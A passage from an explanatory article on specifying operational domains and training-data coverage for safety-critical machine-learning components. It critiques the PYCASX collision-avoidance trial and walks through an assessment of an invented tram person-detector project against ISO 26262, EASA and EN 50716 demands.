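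| 5. Model architecture and inputs | Guidance on choosing what the model receives | None directly; related to DA-06 and LM-01 |

The process was tried on PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. Its neural networks compress large tables of precalculated advice, which are hard to store on certified aircraft hardware. The VCAS network advises on climbing and descending, and the HCAS network advises on turning.

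The concept of operations describes the current system, the reasons for changing it, the new system, the division of tasks between pilot and machine, and a set of scenarios. Some scenarios must show the system outside its intended conditions, so that users can see its limits and what happens when it reaches them.

In the second step, developers write a table with the same three top-level groups as ISO 34503. Its columns list each attribute, its place in the hierarchy, its value, its unit, and whether it is included or excluded. They then refine the table using relevant standards and expert advice, and check it against the scenarios. The table for PYCASX has 37 entries, such as an altitude of 10,000 to 66,000 feet and a vertical speed of up to 5,000 feet per minute in either direction.

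The functional decomposition divides PYCASX into detecting other aircraft, deciding on advice, and presenting the advice to the pilot. Only the functions that choose the best advice use machine learning, so only those need the fourth step.

That step is the most useful part of the framework for a data team. Developers go through the system's table and ask whether each attribute is a physical range or something that affects how the data is distributed. For VCAS, Werner and colleagues dropped the aircraft's coordinates but kept the flight rules, because these influence how pilots fly. They then converted the remaining attributes into what the component perceives. VCAS needs the difference in altitude between two aircraft, not the altitude of each. If both approach each other at 5,000 feet per minute, with up to 60 seconds left, the largest difference that matters is

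2 × 5,000 ft/min × 1 min = 10,000 ft

which is the limit in the VCAS table. A reader can trace it to the system's table and check the arithmetic.

Developers next look for properties of the sensors, draw a diagram of the objects in an encounter and their attributes, and search existing datasets for attributes they have missed. For VCAS, the diagram added the pilot's reaction time, and the existing dataset added nothing. The second table adds columns for the distribution of each attribute and the sensor that supplies it. Finally, independent experts should review the result, using additional datasets if possible.

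### What the PYCASX trial does not show

Werner and colleagues divided five of their seven objectives into 11 demands and judged that they had met eight fully and three partly. The results table leaves out the other two objectives, which concern architecture. The mapping is a self-assessment, since the paper credits Werner with work on both the method and its validation. This is normal for a research paper, but an assessor would have questions about several entries.

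The demand to capture the operating conditions is marked as completely met, but the system's table excludes "adverse conditions" in the weather with the value "any", which is no clearer than "varying weather". Under the framework's rules, nobody may operate the system in an excluded condition, so read literally, the table would require a crew to switch off its collision warnings in bad weather. The table also allows every latitude and longitude on Earth, although the concept of operations restricts PYCASX to European airspace.

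The pilot's reaction time is set to zero, as in earlier research on these networks. If a real pilot took five seconds to respond, two aircraft closing at a combined 10,000 feet per minute would come 833 feet closer in that time. The tables also assume GPS has no error. Both assumptions are at least explicit, but an operator could not accept a reaction time of zero.

The distribution column is a more serious problem. For HCAS, seven of the 18 attributes have one fixed value, and the column is blank for the other 11. Werner and colleagues explain that developers can fill it in only after collecting the data, but a distribution copied from the dataset cannot show whether the dataset is representative. They also use the aircraft's turning ability to illustrate how a stated distribution prevents biased training data, yet they leave its distribution blank.

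The paper acknowledges that its format cannot express a rule involving several parameters. The table therefore could not include the tram's fog rule, although EASA asks for dependencies between parameters.

The claim of finer detail comes from a comparison with the MLEAP Consortium's domain for the same kind of collision-avoidance system. That domain has six attributes, while Werner and colleagues count 16 for HCAS, though their table lists 18. One of the added attributes is the type of aircraft, which keeps helicopters out of a dataset meant for aeroplanes. More attributes do not always mean wider coverage, however, since the MLEAP domain covers encounters up to 101 seconds ahead and the HCAS table stops at 60.

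Nobody used the new tables to collect a dataset, train a network or run a simulation, so the trial provides no evidence about performance or safety. It shows that one group could carry out the steps on a well-understood system for which standards and a dataset already existed. Werner and colleagues recommend another trial on a system without existing standards.

### Assessing the tram's domain

In the invented project, the tram operator asks an assessor from another city to examine the domain description. Five rows of the assessment look like this:

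| Demand | Does it apply? | Evidence offered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each domain parameter to the operational domain (EASA) | As written | A source beside every limit in the domain document | Met |
| Derive cases from requirements, classes, boundaries and guesses (ISO 26262) | After adaptation to the whole dataset | Minimum counts for 396 combinations | Not met, because no requirement covers boundaries |
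| Have experts review the parameters (EASA) | As written | Minutes of a review by two drivers | Partly met, because the same drivers had supplied the parameters |
| Measure how much of the code the tests exercise (ISO 26262) | Only to the program that runs the model | A coverage report | Met for the program; gap recorded for the model |
| Control versions and record changes (EN 50716) | After adaptation to the domain and labelling rules | A change log that includes the entry on steam | Met |

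The failure in the second row is easy to miss because the dataset meets every requirement the team wrote. The stress test set contains 299 encounters in fog with a person 10–30 metres away, and the detector found the person every time. The assessor asks for the exact distances and learns that only 11 of these people were more than 25 metres away, because the crew had placed its actors where the camera could see them well.

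A tram travelling at 30 km/h, the limit in fog, needs about 27 metres to stop. If the detector first recognises a person at 25 metres, the tram will still be moving at about 9 km/h when it reaches them. The test result therefore provides almost no information about the distances that matter most.

To fix this, the team adds a requirement for 299 encounters in fog at 28–30 metres and records them with different people on different days. Until the results are available, the operator lowers the speed limit in fog to 25 km/h, at which a tram can stop within about 20 metres. The assessor also asks the team to look for the same fault in the longest distance band, where a tram at 50 km/h needs 71 of the 75 metres to stop.

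The third row needs a different fix. Before seeing the document, drivers from another depot should list the conditions they would expect, since people who read a list first tend to comment on what is in it.

### Can a compliant process still produce the wrong domain?

A process can comply with a standard and still produce an incomplete domain definition, because compliance shows only that the team took certain steps. If the drivers, safety engineers and reviewers all forget that people sometimes lie on the track, the team can carry out every step correctly and still leave that case out of the definition.

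Salay and Czarnecki describe ISO 26262 as relying on sufficiently rigorous development, more than on measuring the error rate, to reduce the risk of software failure to an acceptable level. One of the engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues complained about this emphasis. The principle is reasonable for a program, because careful reviews catch many coding mistakes. It is weaker for a domain description, where the worst mistake is an omission, which a careful review of the existing entries may not reveal.

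The best argument for recording the process is that other people can then find its errors. All the questions about PYCASX came from comparing its tables with one another and with the accompanying text. If the developers had not written down their assumptions, nobody outside the team could have objected to a reaction time of zero. However, a reader can spot a wrong entry much more easily than a missing one. Recording the process also helps only if someone reads the record critically, and a team that expects reviewers just to sign it has little reason to write down anything awkward.

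Some aviation researchers want to replace lists of required activities with arguments about a few general properties, called Overarching Properties. Developers have to argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra is harmless. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies this approach to a learned system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. It sets out the premises of each argument to help identify and reduce risks. For a dataset domain, the team would have to support the premise that its list of conditions is complete enough with evidence, instead of only recording that it had made the list. If nobody challenges the argument, it can still show no more than a completed checklist would.

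### What to ask for beyond the documents

An assessor should start with the data, picking images at random and tracing each one back to its requirement and hazard to check that the traceability works in practice. The sample need not be large. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 29 independently labelled images has more than a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label. The assessor should also choose some combinations from the domain and ask to see their images, because a script may be counting incorrect tags.

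The assessor should also spend an hour on the history of the domain description. If the description never changed between the first interview and the final test, probably nobody looked for mistakes, since almost every real project finds something to correct. Removed conditions deserve the most attention. For each one, the assessor should ask who approved the removal and what now prevents the tram from meeting that condition. If the answer is a speed limit, the assessor should then ask for the speed logs.

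The team should also be able to explain why the first version of the system needed machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring developers to use ordinary programming for any function they can specify completely. Recognising a person can't be specified this way, but they think detecting any obstacle within 10 metres can, given suitable sensors. A tram also has to stop for a fallen tree, so the assessor could reasonably ask for a programmed obstacle detector alongside the learned person detector. The programmed detector might still stop the tram for someone whose posture or clothing the domain description had left out.

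Finally, the assessor should spend a day on the line in bad weather with a driver who was not interviewed, and write down everything that makes the driver slow down. Anything on that list that is missing from the domain description is a finding, even if the paperwork is complete. The assessor can then stage a few of these situations and record them with the tram's camera, without telling the team which ones to expect. A few dozen recordings are too few to establish a miss rate of 1%, but a single miss in a situation that the domain description does not mention would be enough reason to reopen it.
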